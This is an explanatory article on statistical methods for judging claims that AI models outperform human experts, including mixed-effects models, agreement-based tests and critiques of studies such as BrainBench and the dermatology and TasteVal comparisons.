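An analyst who counts answers instead of people can reach the opposite conclusion. If the exam had 100 questions, the three people gave 300 answers, 180 of them right. Treating those answers as unrelated gives a standard error of only 2.8 points. Even after allowing for the uncertainty in the model's score, its lead would have a p-value of about 3% and look significant. But 80 of the 120 wrong answers came from one person, and asking that person another 1,000 questions would not show how common such weak experts are.

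If the three people had scored 58, 60 and 62, their average would still be 60, but the standard error would be 1.2 points and the model's lead would have a p-value of 0.7%. Three experts can be enough to show that a model beats the average if their scores are similar.

Recruiting more experts makes the average more precise but doesn't change what it measures. With 27 experts in the original proportions, 18 scoring 80 and nine scoring 20, the standard error falls to 5.5 points and the p-value to about 4%. The model's score is then significantly higher than the experts' average, although 18 of the 27 experts outscore it.

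The same calculation applies to the five astronomers who classified 15 telescope alerts. Their average of 4.6 right answers has a standard error of 0.9. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking got 8 right and GPT-5.4 got 6, and the p-values for their leads over that average are about 1% and 10%, respectively. These figures don't account for the choice of alerts. With a different 15, Claude's score could easily have been two higher or lower.

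### When the questions are a sample too

Radiologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A new scanner might look better than an old one because of the particular doctors or patients in the study. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several doctors (the readers) usually interpret the same scans (the cases), and the analysis treats both as samples from larger populations. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published an early version of the method in 1992. It leaves out one case at a time to measure how much each reader's accuracy score depends on that case, then separates the variation among readers from the variation among cases.

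The approach carries over to a language model and J experts who all answer the same I questions. The variance of the model's lead over the average expert is

variance = V₁/J + V₂/I + V₃/(I × J)

where V₁ is the variance of the experts' true scores, V₂ is how much the model's lead over the average expert varies from question to question, and V₃ is the remaining variation in individual answers. The standard error is the square root of the total.

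Suppose the experts' true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of ten points, the model's true score is 70%, and everyone makes mistakes independently. The table gives the standard error of the model's ten-point lead.

| Experts | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 5.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 30 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |

With three experts, the standard error would be 5.8 points even with unlimited questions, and with 100 questions, it would be 4.6 points even with unlimited experts. Having many questions can't make up for having few experts, or the reverse, so researchers with a fixed budget should work out which of the first two terms is larger before they spend it.

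This analysis gives a sound margin of error for the average, but it doesn't estimate how many experts the model would beat. That estimate also requires a description of how much the experts vary in ability.

### Estimating the share of experts a model exceeds

A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that uses everyone's answers at once while keeping track of who gave them. (In the rest of this part, "the AI" means the language model, to avoid confusion.) A simple version has two equations:

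log-odds that expert j gets question i right = μ + aⱼ − bᵢ

log-odds that the AI gets question i right = μ + δ − bᵢ

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.85. Here μ is the log-odds for an average expert on an average question, aⱼ is how much better or worse expert j is, bᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and δ is the AI's lead over the average expert. The equations are called "mixed" because μ and δ are fixed numbers, while the experts' abilities and the questions' difficulties are random draws from two bell curves. Psychologists score tests with very similar equations, known as item response theory. Burnell and colleagues suggest that combining an AI system's results across tasks this way is more robust than adding them up.

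If the experts' abilities have a standard deviation of σ, the share of the profession that the AI exceeds is

share = Φ(δ/σ)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose an average expert would get 60% of average questions right and the AI would get 70%, which makes δ about 0.44. If σ is 0.5, the AI exceeds about 81% of experts. If σ is 1, so that the experts differ more, it exceeds only 67%.

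The analyst can estimate an interval for the share by refitting the equations to many resampled sets of experts and questions and recording the share each time. If δ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.84 and σ were known to be 0.5, the share would range from 53% to 95%. In practice σ is also uncertain, and it is estimated very poorly from a handful of experts. A mixed-effects model can be fitted with few answers per person, but it still needs a reasonable number of people.

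#### Experts who gave few answers

Mixed-effects models pull each person's estimated ability towards the group's average, and they pull hardest on those who answered least. When answers are right or wrong, a simplified version of the adjustment is

adjusted score = group average + n/(n + k) × (own score − group average)

where n is the person's number of answers and k is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance of the experts' true scores. With an average of 60% and a standard deviation of ten points, k is 23. An expert who gets nine out of ten questions right has an adjusted score of 69%, because a lucky run is the likeliest explanation for much of that 90%. An expert who gets 180 out of 200 right has an adjusted score of 87%.

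The adjustment stops people with very few answers from filling the top and bottom of the ranking, but it also puts people's scores closer together than their true abilities are. Counting the adjusted scores below the AI's would therefore exaggerate the share of people that an above-average AI exceeds. The formula with Φ avoids this because it uses the estimated spread of true ability.

#### Two assumptions that can fail

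The question terms let an analyst compare people who answered different questions. In the earlier example of the generalist and the specialist, the unmatched per-person average put the AI slightly ahead, but the equations correctly put both experts ahead of the AI. This works only because the AI answered both the easy and the hard questions, so its scores show how much the two sets differ in difficulty.

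That works if questions that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that there is enough evidence of correlated errors to support a common scale, provided researchers find a good measure of difficulty. Even with correlated errors, some questions may be hard only for people or only for machines. An analyst can add a term for the AI's own strengths and weaknesses, but this widens the interval for δ.

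Assuming a bell curve is more dangerous. Suppose two-thirds of a large profession score 80% and one-third score 20%, on questions of equal difficulty. An AI that scores 70% outscores one-third of them. But a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation in log-odds puts the AI above 62% of experts, and recruiting more experts won't correct the error. Plotting the experts' individual scores would reveal it. The estimated share is most useful when that plot shows a single cluster with nobody far outside it.

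### Placing a model on a human scale

Two papers from 2026 propose routinely reporting where a model falls in the distribution of human performance. Burnell and colleagues would do this separately for ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For the human baseline, they suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model might be above the human median on eight abilities and far below it on the other two, which a single overall score would hide. The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems because many of the tests needed don't exist yet.

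A model that beats the median on all ten abilities outscores half of the sample on each one, but it could be a different half each time. The share of people it outscores on all ten may be much smaller than half.

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in these profiles: badly designed tasks, tasks that fail to isolate the intended ability, and the randomness of the model's answers. The size of the human sample also affects the uncertainty, particularly when the model scores near the top of the human range. If one person in a sample of 100 outscores the model, a 95% interval for the model's percentile runs from about 95 to almost 100. If ten people in a sample of 1,000 outscore it, the interval is 98.2 to 99.5.

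Short tests distort percentiles too. Suppose people's true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of ten points, and the model's true score is 70%, which is better than 84% of them. On a test of only 20 questions, luck spreads people's scores much further, so a model that scored exactly 70% would outscore only about 75% of them. The ability estimates from a mixed-effects model can correct for this.

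Romero and colleagues want a scale based on the entire world population. They start with an existing system that rates, from 0 to 5, how much a question demands of 18 capabilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention. In that system, each level up is supposed to mean that roughly a tenth as many people would succeed. To check this, they needed the share of humanity that could answer each question, but the available results come from narrower groups, such as the 15-year-olds who take the international PISA tests. So they asked language models to estimate the world's success rate from the group's, taking into account age, schooling, language and health.

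The test used groups whose overall results were already known. A language model saw how a subgroup, such as women or younger people, had done on a question and predicted the whole sample's success rate. On a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, the average error was between 3 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 6.8 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were between 12 and 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the unadjusted rates would apparently have been better for ranking the questions by difficulty.

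No data set contains the world population's true success rates, so this test covers only the easier step from part of a sample to the whole sample. The results also show that the original levels were uneven. By the language models' estimates, each level up reduced the number of people who would succeed to about one-seventeenth for attention but hardly changed it for comprehension.

A scale of this kind could help readers interpret results on tests that no human has taken, but it is less suited to claims about experts. A question that one person in a thousand could answer may be routine for a specialist, so a model can rank extremely high among all people and still be below average for the profession it is said to beat.

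### The AltRA-Test

The *AltRA-Test*, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026 as a successor to the alt-test, also compares a model with a group when there is no answer key. It measures whether a panel of annotators agrees less when the model's label replaces one of theirs, rather than testing the model against each annotator.

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, that is as large as the original set.
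2. For each item, draw three of the labels that humans gave it.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Measure agreement across all the human panels, and again across all the mixed ones, with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.
5. Subtract the human panels' agreement from the mixed panels' and add a margin. By default, this is a tenth of the humans' disagreement, meaning 1 minus their alpha.
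6. Repeat the process several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

When the humans' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. Ignoring random variation, the model then passes if the mixed panels' alpha is above 0.56.

None of these steps depends on who gave which label, so the test also works on data sets unsuitable for a person-by-person count. In one of the paper's 20 data sets, on hate speech, 7,912 annotators labelled about six of the evaluated items each.

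#### What the simulations cover

Omar and colleagues simulated labelling tasks with known correct labels and varied how often the humans and the model gave a random label instead. With 200 items, the model passed 98% of the time when it was more accurate than the humans and about 1% of the time when it was less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the time when it was more accurate. The *AltRA-Test* generally accepted more of the better models than the alt-test did at the same rate of wrong acceptances, and its advantage was largest with few items. Omar and colleagues suspect this is because it combines all the annotators' labels in one statistic instead of splitting them by person.

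The test is unreliable when the humans hardly agree. When their alpha was below 0.05, a model that labelled items at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.2.

In these simulations, however, every human annotator in a data set was equally accurate. Some versions gave annotators different biases or split them into groups with different opinions, but none included one annotator who was much worse than the rest, which is when averages are most misleading.

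Suppose there are four equally common labels. Two annotators are right 92.5% of the time, and a third picks labels at random and is right 25% of the time. The humans' alpha is 0.27, above the recommended minimum. A model that is right 77.5% of the time raises alpha to 0.37 and passes, although it is clearly worse than two of the three annotators. Given enough items, any model that is right more than about 45% of the time would pass. The margin accounts for part of this, but without it the threshold would still be only about 59%. A model worse than most of the annotators can pass because its label sometimes replaces one from the annotator who guesses, and the gain in agreement in those cases outweighs the loss in the others.

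#### Results on real data

Omar and colleagues compared their test with the alt-test on nine data sets that met the requirements of both, using a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test. The two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 combinations of model and data set. The *AltRA-Test* accepted the model in 44 combinations and the alt-test in 42, but these were not always the same combinations. On EPIC, a data set about irony, the *AltRA-Test* accepted nine of the 11 models and the alt-test accepted none. On DICES-350, a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, the *AltRA-Test* accepted four and the alt-test accepted nine.

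These data sets have no answer key, so nobody can tell which verdicts were right. On EPIC, different annotators labelled different items, and the alt-test may have lacked enough evidence about each person. On DICES-350, all 123 annotators labelled every conversation, so that explanation doesn't apply. Gemini 3.7 Flash won against 81% of them in the alt-test, yet putting its labels into the panels cut the panels' alpha from 0.20 to about 0.10. One possible reason is that Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and the alt-test's scoring does not. The tests also use different margins.

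Combining everyone's labels can also hide differences between people. When Omar and colleagues repeated the *AltRA-Test* on DICES-350 within 13 demographic groups, only one of the four accepted models, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

Only one data set, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against correct answers. It contains people's labels for small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, and the photographs also have official labels. On the 300 photographs in the study, the annotators' average accuracy was 94%. The team tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method, and nine were at least as accurate as the average annotator. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

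That is a good result for a test of whether a model can replace a typical annotator, but the model was compared with the average, which a few careless people could have pulled down. The *AltRA-Test* can't show how many experts a model beats because it doesn't assess each person's record separately.

Adding an answer key wouldn't change this. If researchers measured accuracy instead of agreement, replacing one of three answers with the model's would change the panels' accuracy, on average, by a third of the difference between the model's accuracy and the average human's. The procedure would therefore still only compare averages.

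#### A test for blending in

An older method, the Statistical Turing Test, checks whether a model can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing the group's behaviour. He, Leng and colleagues proposed it in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). The model's labels replace all of one annotator's labels, then all of the next one's, and so on, and the analyst compares the average agreement of these mixed groups with that of the original group. It is an equivalence test, so a model fails if it makes the group agree much less or much more.

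The two-sided rule suits a study of human disagreement, where an unusually consistent machine would distort the results, but it is unsuitable for testing whether a model outperforms people, because a model may fail by labelling more accurately than they do. On DICES-350, only two models passed the Statistical Turing Test. Omar and colleagues also ran a one-sided version that doesn't penalise a model for increasing agreement, and three models passed.

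### Beating the average annotator without an answer key

Researchers can sometimes prove that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, even when the annotators' labels are the only standard. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) do this in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* by finding an upper bound on the humans' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

The ceiling comes from how often the annotators agree. Two people who are both right must give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is never less likely to be right because another is right. The average annotator's accuracy then can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. If that agreement is 81%, the average annotator is right at most 90% of the time.

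The floor on the model's accuracy is how often it matches the humans' combined label, such as the majority vote. This also assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. Shared mistakes are then balanced by cases in which the model is right and the combined label is wrong. A model that matches the combined label 92% of the time is therefore right at least 92% of the time, and beats an average annotator whose ceiling is 90%.

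Xu and colleagues applied this to systems of the time. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling for the average annotator was 90.4%, and a system called SemBERT matched the combined labels on 91.9% of 10,000 examples. Using a tighter estimate of the ceiling, 87.9%, they were over 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. On a smaller test of judging whether film reviews were positive, the best system was also above the ceiling, but their confidence was only 62%.

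The assumption behind the floor is less likely to hold. Models often learn from labels that similar annotators produced, so they can pick up the annotators' shared mistakes. A model that repeats those mistakes matches the majority more often than it is right. Both assumptions held in two artificial tasks with known answers, in which people and a simple vision system identified the most common colour or shape in a picture. Xu and colleagues still advise checking both assumptions against a small set of trustworthy labels.

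Their tighter ceiling can also be too low when annotators differ in skill, because it leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves, which the stricter version counts as perfect. Suppose three annotators are right 80%, 80% and 20% of the time, make their mistakes independently and never give the same wrong label. The pairs agree 64%, 16% and 16% of the time, or 32% on average, and the square root of that gives a ceiling of 57%. The annotators' true average is 60%, so a model that was right 58% of the time could pass as better than the average human. The stricter version gives 74%, which is safely above the true average. SemBERT scored above both ceilings, so this problem doesn't undermine its result.

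### How many people a model is worth

Researchers can also compare a model with small teams. The "number needed to beat" described earlier does this, and older work on online abuse used a similar measure. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) trained a simple classifier to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments in *Ex Machina*. They collected 20 human labels for each of 8,000 comments. For each comment, they randomly chose ten labels as the standard and used one to ten of the others as a human prediction of it.

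The table gives two of their measures. The first is the percentage chance that a comment the standard counts as an attack scores higher than one it doesn't. The second is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between a comment's score and the share of people who considered it an attack.

| Who made the predictions | Telling attacks from other comments | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 88.5 | 53.6 |
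| 3 people | 95.5 | 64.8 |
| 5 people | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| 10 people | 98.5 | 71.1 |
| The classifier | 97.2 | 66.0 |

Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that the classifier was as good as three people, but on the first measure it was about as good as five. The number of people a model matches therefore depends on the measure, and also on who the people are. Wulczyn and colleagues used crowdworkers, and they warn that Wikipedia's own editors might disagree with them about what counts as an attack.

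*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) keeps track of which people were in each team. Eight research assistants and GPT-4 rated 30 statements from online discussions on four criteria, such as novelty and the use of examples. The researchers formed every possible pair and trio of assistants, averaged each team's ratings, and checked whether the team or GPT-4 came closer to the average of the assistants outside the team. GPT-4 came closer than single assistants on all four criteria and closer than pairs on three, but trios came closer than GPT-4 on all four.

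Averaging alone explains much of that pattern. If one person's ratings are typically off by one point and people's errors are unrelated, a pair's average is typically off by about 0.71 points and a trio's by 0.58. A model that is typically off by 0.65 points would beat individuals and pairs but lose to trios, even if no member of the trio was better than the model. Eight assistants can form 56 different trios, but the trios share members, so they provide far fewer than 56 independent comparisons.

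A model's errors can also be easier to fix than a person's. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated the use of examples 0.64 points lower than the assistants did. Gelauff and colleagues report that correcting for such consistent differences improves GPT-4's performance.

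## Published claims read both ways

The two published claims that Calderon and colleagues single out cannot be converted into person-by-person counts. The study behind the neurology claim has no record of individual results. The study behind the neuroscience claim covers 171 people, but each answered only a handful of questions. Other studies do count people, but mostly by raw scores, so their counts include wins that could be luck.

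### The neurology questions

In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 1,956 multiple-choice questions from a bank that resembles the written examination for American neurologists. GPT-4 got 85.0% right and GPT-3.5 got 66.8%, compared with an average of 73.8% for the bank's human users.

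The human figure comes from the bank's website, which gives the percentage of users who got each question right. These percentages don't show how many questions anyone answered or how well any one person did overall. The 17.9 in brackets after the 73.8 in the study's main table must be the spread of the questions' percentages, since the study had no scores for people. A reader could easily take it for the spread of people's scores.

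Very different groups of users could have the same average of 73.8%. If every user scored 73.8%, GPT-4 would beat them all. If seven in ten scored 88% and the rest scored 40.7%, GPT-4 would beat only three in ten. The second case is not especially likely, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

However, GPT-4's lead over the average user is solid. GPT-4 tended to do better on the questions that users found easier, so the standard error of its 11-point lead is at most about 0.9 points if we treat the users' percentages as fixed. Every question also counts once for the users and once for GPT-4, so both have the same mix of easy and hard questions. We don't know who the users were, or whether stronger users tended to answer different questions from weaker ones.

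In the study's results by topic, GPT-4 scored above the human average in 24 of 26 topics, all except epilepsy and ethics. After a correction for multiple tests, its lead was statistically significant in only one, a group of 482 questions on behaviour, cognition and psychology. Many of the other topics had fewer than 50 questions. It is accurate to say that GPT-4 led in 24 topics or that it led significantly in one, but neither count shows how many people it outscored.

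A later review, *Large language models for neurology*, reports that GPT-4 scored 82% on what appear to be the same 1,956 questions, and describes this as approaching the lower range of specialists. The figure may come from GPT-4's score of 82.0% on the questions that required more than recall. The description is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 beating the human average by 11 points, unless specialists do much better than the question bank's typical user. Individual scores for practising neurologists would show whether GPT-4 falls below, within or above their range.

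In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, Cho and Sekaran (2026) set out to compare three newer models (ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro) with one another on a similar test, 83 official sample questions from the British specialist examination. To include neurologists in the comparison, researchers would need candidates' answers to the same questions.

### BrainBench and its six questions per expert

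*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) has a better record of its human participants. It introduced BrainBench, a test in which each question asks which of two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's summary is genuine. The other version reports a different result. The 15 language models averaged 81.4% and the human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored above the human average.

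The experts were the 171 of 202 recruits who passed the study's checks. They averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience, although 69 were still doctoral or predoctoral students. Each expert saw nine test questions, but only six came from the 200 that human neuroscientists wrote, which are the basis of the headline figures. GPT-4 wrote the other three. Luo and colleagues also dropped some answers, such as those that took less than five seconds.

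With six questions, a model's best possible result against one expert is six right answers to the expert's none, which gives a p-value of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The alt-test's correction for 171 experts requires a p-value of 0.87% or less, even if the model beats all of them. The winning rate, ω, would therefore be zero however the model and the experts scored.

Adding GPT-4's three questions hardly helps. A 9–0 result has a p-value of 1 in 512, and it would count as a win only if at least 39 experts did that badly. But an expert with the average accuracy of 63.4% has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of getting all nine questions wrong.

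A raw count would be possible but misleading. Suppose every expert had a true accuracy of exactly 63.4%. About 29% of them would still get five or six questions right by luck, and so score above the models' 81.4%. The count would put the average model ahead of only 71% of the experts, even though it was more accurate than all of them.

A person-by-person test would have needed many more questions per expert. If a model's true lead is 18 points and mistakes are independent, the model has an even chance of a win over an expert who answers about 70 questions, and an 80% chance over one who answers about 120. Both figures assume that the model beats all 171 experts, which makes the correction as lenient as possible. BrainBench had enough questions, but few neuroscientists would volunteer to read 120 pairs of summaries.

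#### What the BrainBench average supports

The average is strong evidence even without the person-by-person count. The experts answered nearly equal numbers of questions, so each has similar weight in the pooled average, which should almost match the per-person average. The 18-point gap has a standard error of roughly three points, after allowing for differences between experts and for the choice of questions. Luo and colleagues also looked at only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question. These were right 66.2% of the time, still 15 points below the models.

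An analyst could also use the mixed-effects approach to estimate the share of experts that the average model exceeds. The gap between 63.4% and 81.4% is about 0.93 in log-odds. The model is better than about 97% of the experts if their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, and about 82% if the standard deviation is 1. Luo and colleagues published the participants' data, so other researchers can estimate the spread, and 171 people are enough to make that worthwhile.

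On BrainBench, the questions that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for the models. The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and its difficulty for a model averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. The analyst should therefore estimate difficulty separately for people and models. Random assignment of questions limits the error from differences in difficulty, because no expert was deliberately given an easier set.

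People and models also answered in different ways. The experts read both summaries and chose one. Luo and colleagues instead measured how predictable each version was for the model and counted the more predictable one as its choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, found that models trained on scientific text that ran backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A high BrainBench score is good evidence that a model can identify the likelier result, but weak evidence that it reasons about experiments as a neuroscientist would.

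The human average was also fairly easy to match. Luo and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, entirely on neuroscience papers, and it scored 63%, about the same as the experts. It had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the smallest of the 15 models in the main comparison had about 7 billion.

### Counting people by raw scores

When everyone sits an examination in full, it is easy to count how many people a model outscored. *Large language models for neurology* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 63 of the 77 questions (81.8%) on the Spanish specialist neurology examination. It ranked 17th among the 120 neurologists who took it, outscoring roughly six in seven of them.

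This ranking uses raw scores, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of thirty. If GPT-4 and the neurologists made their mistakes independently, a ten-question lead would mean about 20 questions that only GPT-4 got right and 10 that only the neurologist got right. As in the earlier example, the p-value for that split is 4.9%, just low enough to be significant in a single test. A neurologist who got 54 right would therefore rank below GPT-4 without being significantly worse.

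The correction for 120 tests is much more demanding. To reach an ω of one half, GPT-4 would have to lead each of 60 neurologists by about 16 questions, so each of those 60 would have to have scored about 61% or less. The ranking doesn't show how many did. It does show where GPT-4 would have placed among that year's candidates, but claiming that it knows more neurology than most of them requires their individual marks.

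#### 136 of 157 dermatologists

The largest raw count in this group comes from image recognition. *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (2019) tested a specialised neural network, not a language model, on 100 magnified photographs of skin. The dermatologists, from 12 German university hospitals, caught on average 74.1% of the melanomas (sensitivity) and cleared 60% of the harmless moles (specificity). At the same sensitivity, the network cleared 86.5% of the moles.

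The 136 are the dermatologists whom the network outperformed on average sensitivity and specificity, so this is again a count of raw scores. The test also contained only 20 melanomas, because the lowest and highest specificities, 21.3% and 91.3%, are possible only if 80 of the 100 photographs showed harmless moles. Identifying one more or one fewer melanoma therefore changes a dermatologist's sensitivity by five percentage points.

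The typical dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity average 67, and the network's average 80. If the network and the dermatologist make mistakes independently, that 13-point lead has a standard error of nearly 8 points and a p-value of about 4%. After correction for 157 tests, a significant result needs a p-value of 0.9% or less, or a lead of about 18 points. The comparison with the typical dermatologist would therefore probably count as undecided, and the number of significant wins could be far below 136. If the network and the dermatologists tended to misjudge the same photographs, the standard error would be smaller and the number of significant wins higher.

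Averages can also mislead here because dermatologists differ in caution as well as skill. Suppose one dermatologist catches 95% of melanomas and clears 50% of moles, while another catches 50% and clears 95%. Under the usual bell-curve model of such decisions, they are equally skilled, but the first diagnoses melanoma on weaker evidence. They average 72.5% on both measures. A network with the same skill, set to catch 72.5% of melanomas, would clear 85% of moles. It would appear to beat the average dermatologist by nearly 13 points without being any better at telling melanomas from moles.

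The dermatologists' sensitivities ranged from 40% to 100%, which suggests that they varied a great deal in caution. This variation could explain part of the network's 26.5-point lead in specificity, though probably not all of it. A fairer count would match the network's sensitivity to each dermatologist's and then compare how many benign moles each cleared.

Readers can at least see from the count that 21 dermatologists were not outperformed. A second paper from 2019, *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists in melanoma image classification* by Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, has no number in its title, so someone who read only the title could think the claim covers the whole profession.

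#### 101 radiologists

A 2019 study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, described in The ASCO Post, compared a specialised AI system with 101 radiologists at reading breast x-rays. The system was about as accurate as the average radiologist but always less accurate than the best one. The comparison used 2,652 examinations from nine earlier studies, in which the radiologists had made 28,296 readings.

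Both findings fit an AI in the upper half of the profession, but they also fit one that is just as skilled as everyone else. The nine studies had about 11 radiologists each. If the AI and all the radiologists were equally skilled, the AI would have a 1 in 12 chance of ranking first in any one study, and nearly half the time it would not rank first in any of the nine. "Always poorer than the best" is therefore weak evidence that the best radiologists were more skilled than the AI.

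A count of how many readers a system outscored is more useful when the group of readers is larger. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained readers, using 1,200 mammograms from the British screening programme. If a system outscored 60% of a random sample that large, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession it would outscore would run only from about 57% to 63%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the choice of mammograms.

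### Both measures on claims from 2026

The study of five astronomers and 15 telescope alerts, described earlier, is one of the few recent studies that publish every person's score. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking scored higher than the astronomers' average and, by a raw count, higher than each of the five.

After correction, the model has no significant wins. Its p-values against the two weakest astronomers are at least 1.6% and 3.1%. The stricter correction requires one p-value of at most 0.4% for one significant win, or two of at most 0.9% for two. Even the older, more lenient correction sets these limits at 1% and 2%.

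*TasteBench* compares models with the median member of a panel. Its food task, based on more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 foods, is to predict which of two plant-based products people will rate higher. The best model scored 0.661 and the median panel member scored 0.650 on the same pairs, so by raw scores the model did better than at least half of the panel. But if the scores cover all 935 pairs in the task, the model's lead is only about ten pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the model and the panel member would differ on about 420 pairs, and a lead of ten would be only half a standard error. The result supports a claim that the model is about level with a typical panel member.

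Some reports give a large fraction that doesn't count people. In EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), the model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, after up to 12 hours spent improving programs that already worked. That is 86% of tasks, not 86% of experts, so it is a different kind of result from beating 136 of 157 dermatologists (87%), even though the percentages are close. If one programmer had written the 14 solutions that the model failed to beat and 20 others had written the rest, the model would have beaten 20 of 21 people. If 14 programmers had each written one of those 14 solutions and several that the model beat, the model would have beaten all of them on most of their tasks but none of them on every task.

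### Beating the best attempt on each task

*TasteVal* measures how efficiently a researcher chooses AI experiments by comparing how much computing time different researchers need to reach the same score. Each of 24 experts made one attempt at one of eight tasks, with at least two experts on every task. The human baseline is the experts' best attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

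Using the best attempt on each task as the baseline creates a composite expert who may be better than any real one. Suppose expert A scores 90 on one task and 50 on another, while expert B scores 50 and 90. Both average 70, but the baseline is 90 on each task. A model that scores 80 on each would beat both experts' averages by ten points but score below the baseline on both tasks.

At each score, the baseline uses the least computing time that any expert needed, so it can switch between people in the middle of a task. Choosing the best result also favours lucky ones, which raises the baseline further. Opus 5.5 did not get this advantage, because its result is an average over six runs on each task. Comparing the average expert with the average run would probably have favoured the model more.

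#### What the 2.3 does not show

The multiplier is an average over tasks, and the results for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its score covers seven. If it were 0.8 times as efficient as the best expert on three of them and about five times as efficient on the other four, the overall multiplier would be 2.3. The confidence interval would be roughly 1.2 to 4.5, almost the same as the published one. The published result is therefore compatible with Opus 5.5 being less efficient than the best expert on three of the seven tasks.

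*TasteVal*'s efficiency measure can also enlarge a lead. When the model finishes with a higher score than the expert, the measure counts the full 40 hours of computing time for the expert, even if the expert reached their final score earlier. If an expert made the last improvement after 25 hours and the model reached the same score after 20, the multiplier would be 40/20, or 2, although the expert needed only 25% longer. The same rule favours the expert when the expert finishes ahead.

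The 2.3 is also indirect. *TasteVal* compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converts the result using other models that it can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the human baseline. A simpler measure compares final scores directly, on a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the best expert's gets 1. On that scale, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. Most of its advantage was in reaching a good result sooner.

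Neither interval accounts for the choice of experts, because the calculation treats the human baseline as fixed. Many of the tasks had only two or three people, so a different group could easily have included a faster winner. The intervals do account for the choice of tasks. The rival models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but both their intervals include 1, so neither model has clearly beaten the baseline.

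A person-by-person test is impossible with this design because each expert made one attempt and the model made six. If the model and an expert were equally good, the expert's attempt would come last of the seven one time in seven, so the smallest possible p-value is about 14%, too high to count as a win even before any correction. A raw count would still be easy to publish, because on any task where the model's typical run beats the best expert, it also beats everyone else who tried that task. A list of results for each task would therefore show the minimum number of experts outscored.

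The claim is also limited to tasks with a clear score that researchers could check as they worked. When *TasteVal* withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt these versions, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

### The studies side by side

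The table lists the studies that report how many people took part. A "raw" count includes every lead, even one that could be due to luck.

| Study | People | Questions per person | Model and human average | Person-by-person result | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, BrainBench | 171 | 6, or 9 with GPT-4's questions | 81.4% and 63.4% | No significant win possible | Models beat the average expert by a wide margin |
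| Spanish examination, in *Large language models for neurology* | 120 | 77 | Not the basis of the claim | 17th place, raw | GPT-4 outscored most candidates on this examination |
| *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* | 157 | 100 photographs | Specificity of 86.5% and 60% at equal sensitivity | 136 of 157, raw | The network outscored most of these dermatologists, some perhaps through luck or a difference in caution |
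| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, in The ASCO Post | 101 | About 280 examinations | Comparable | Below the most accurate radiologist, raw | The system is about as accurate as an average radiologist |
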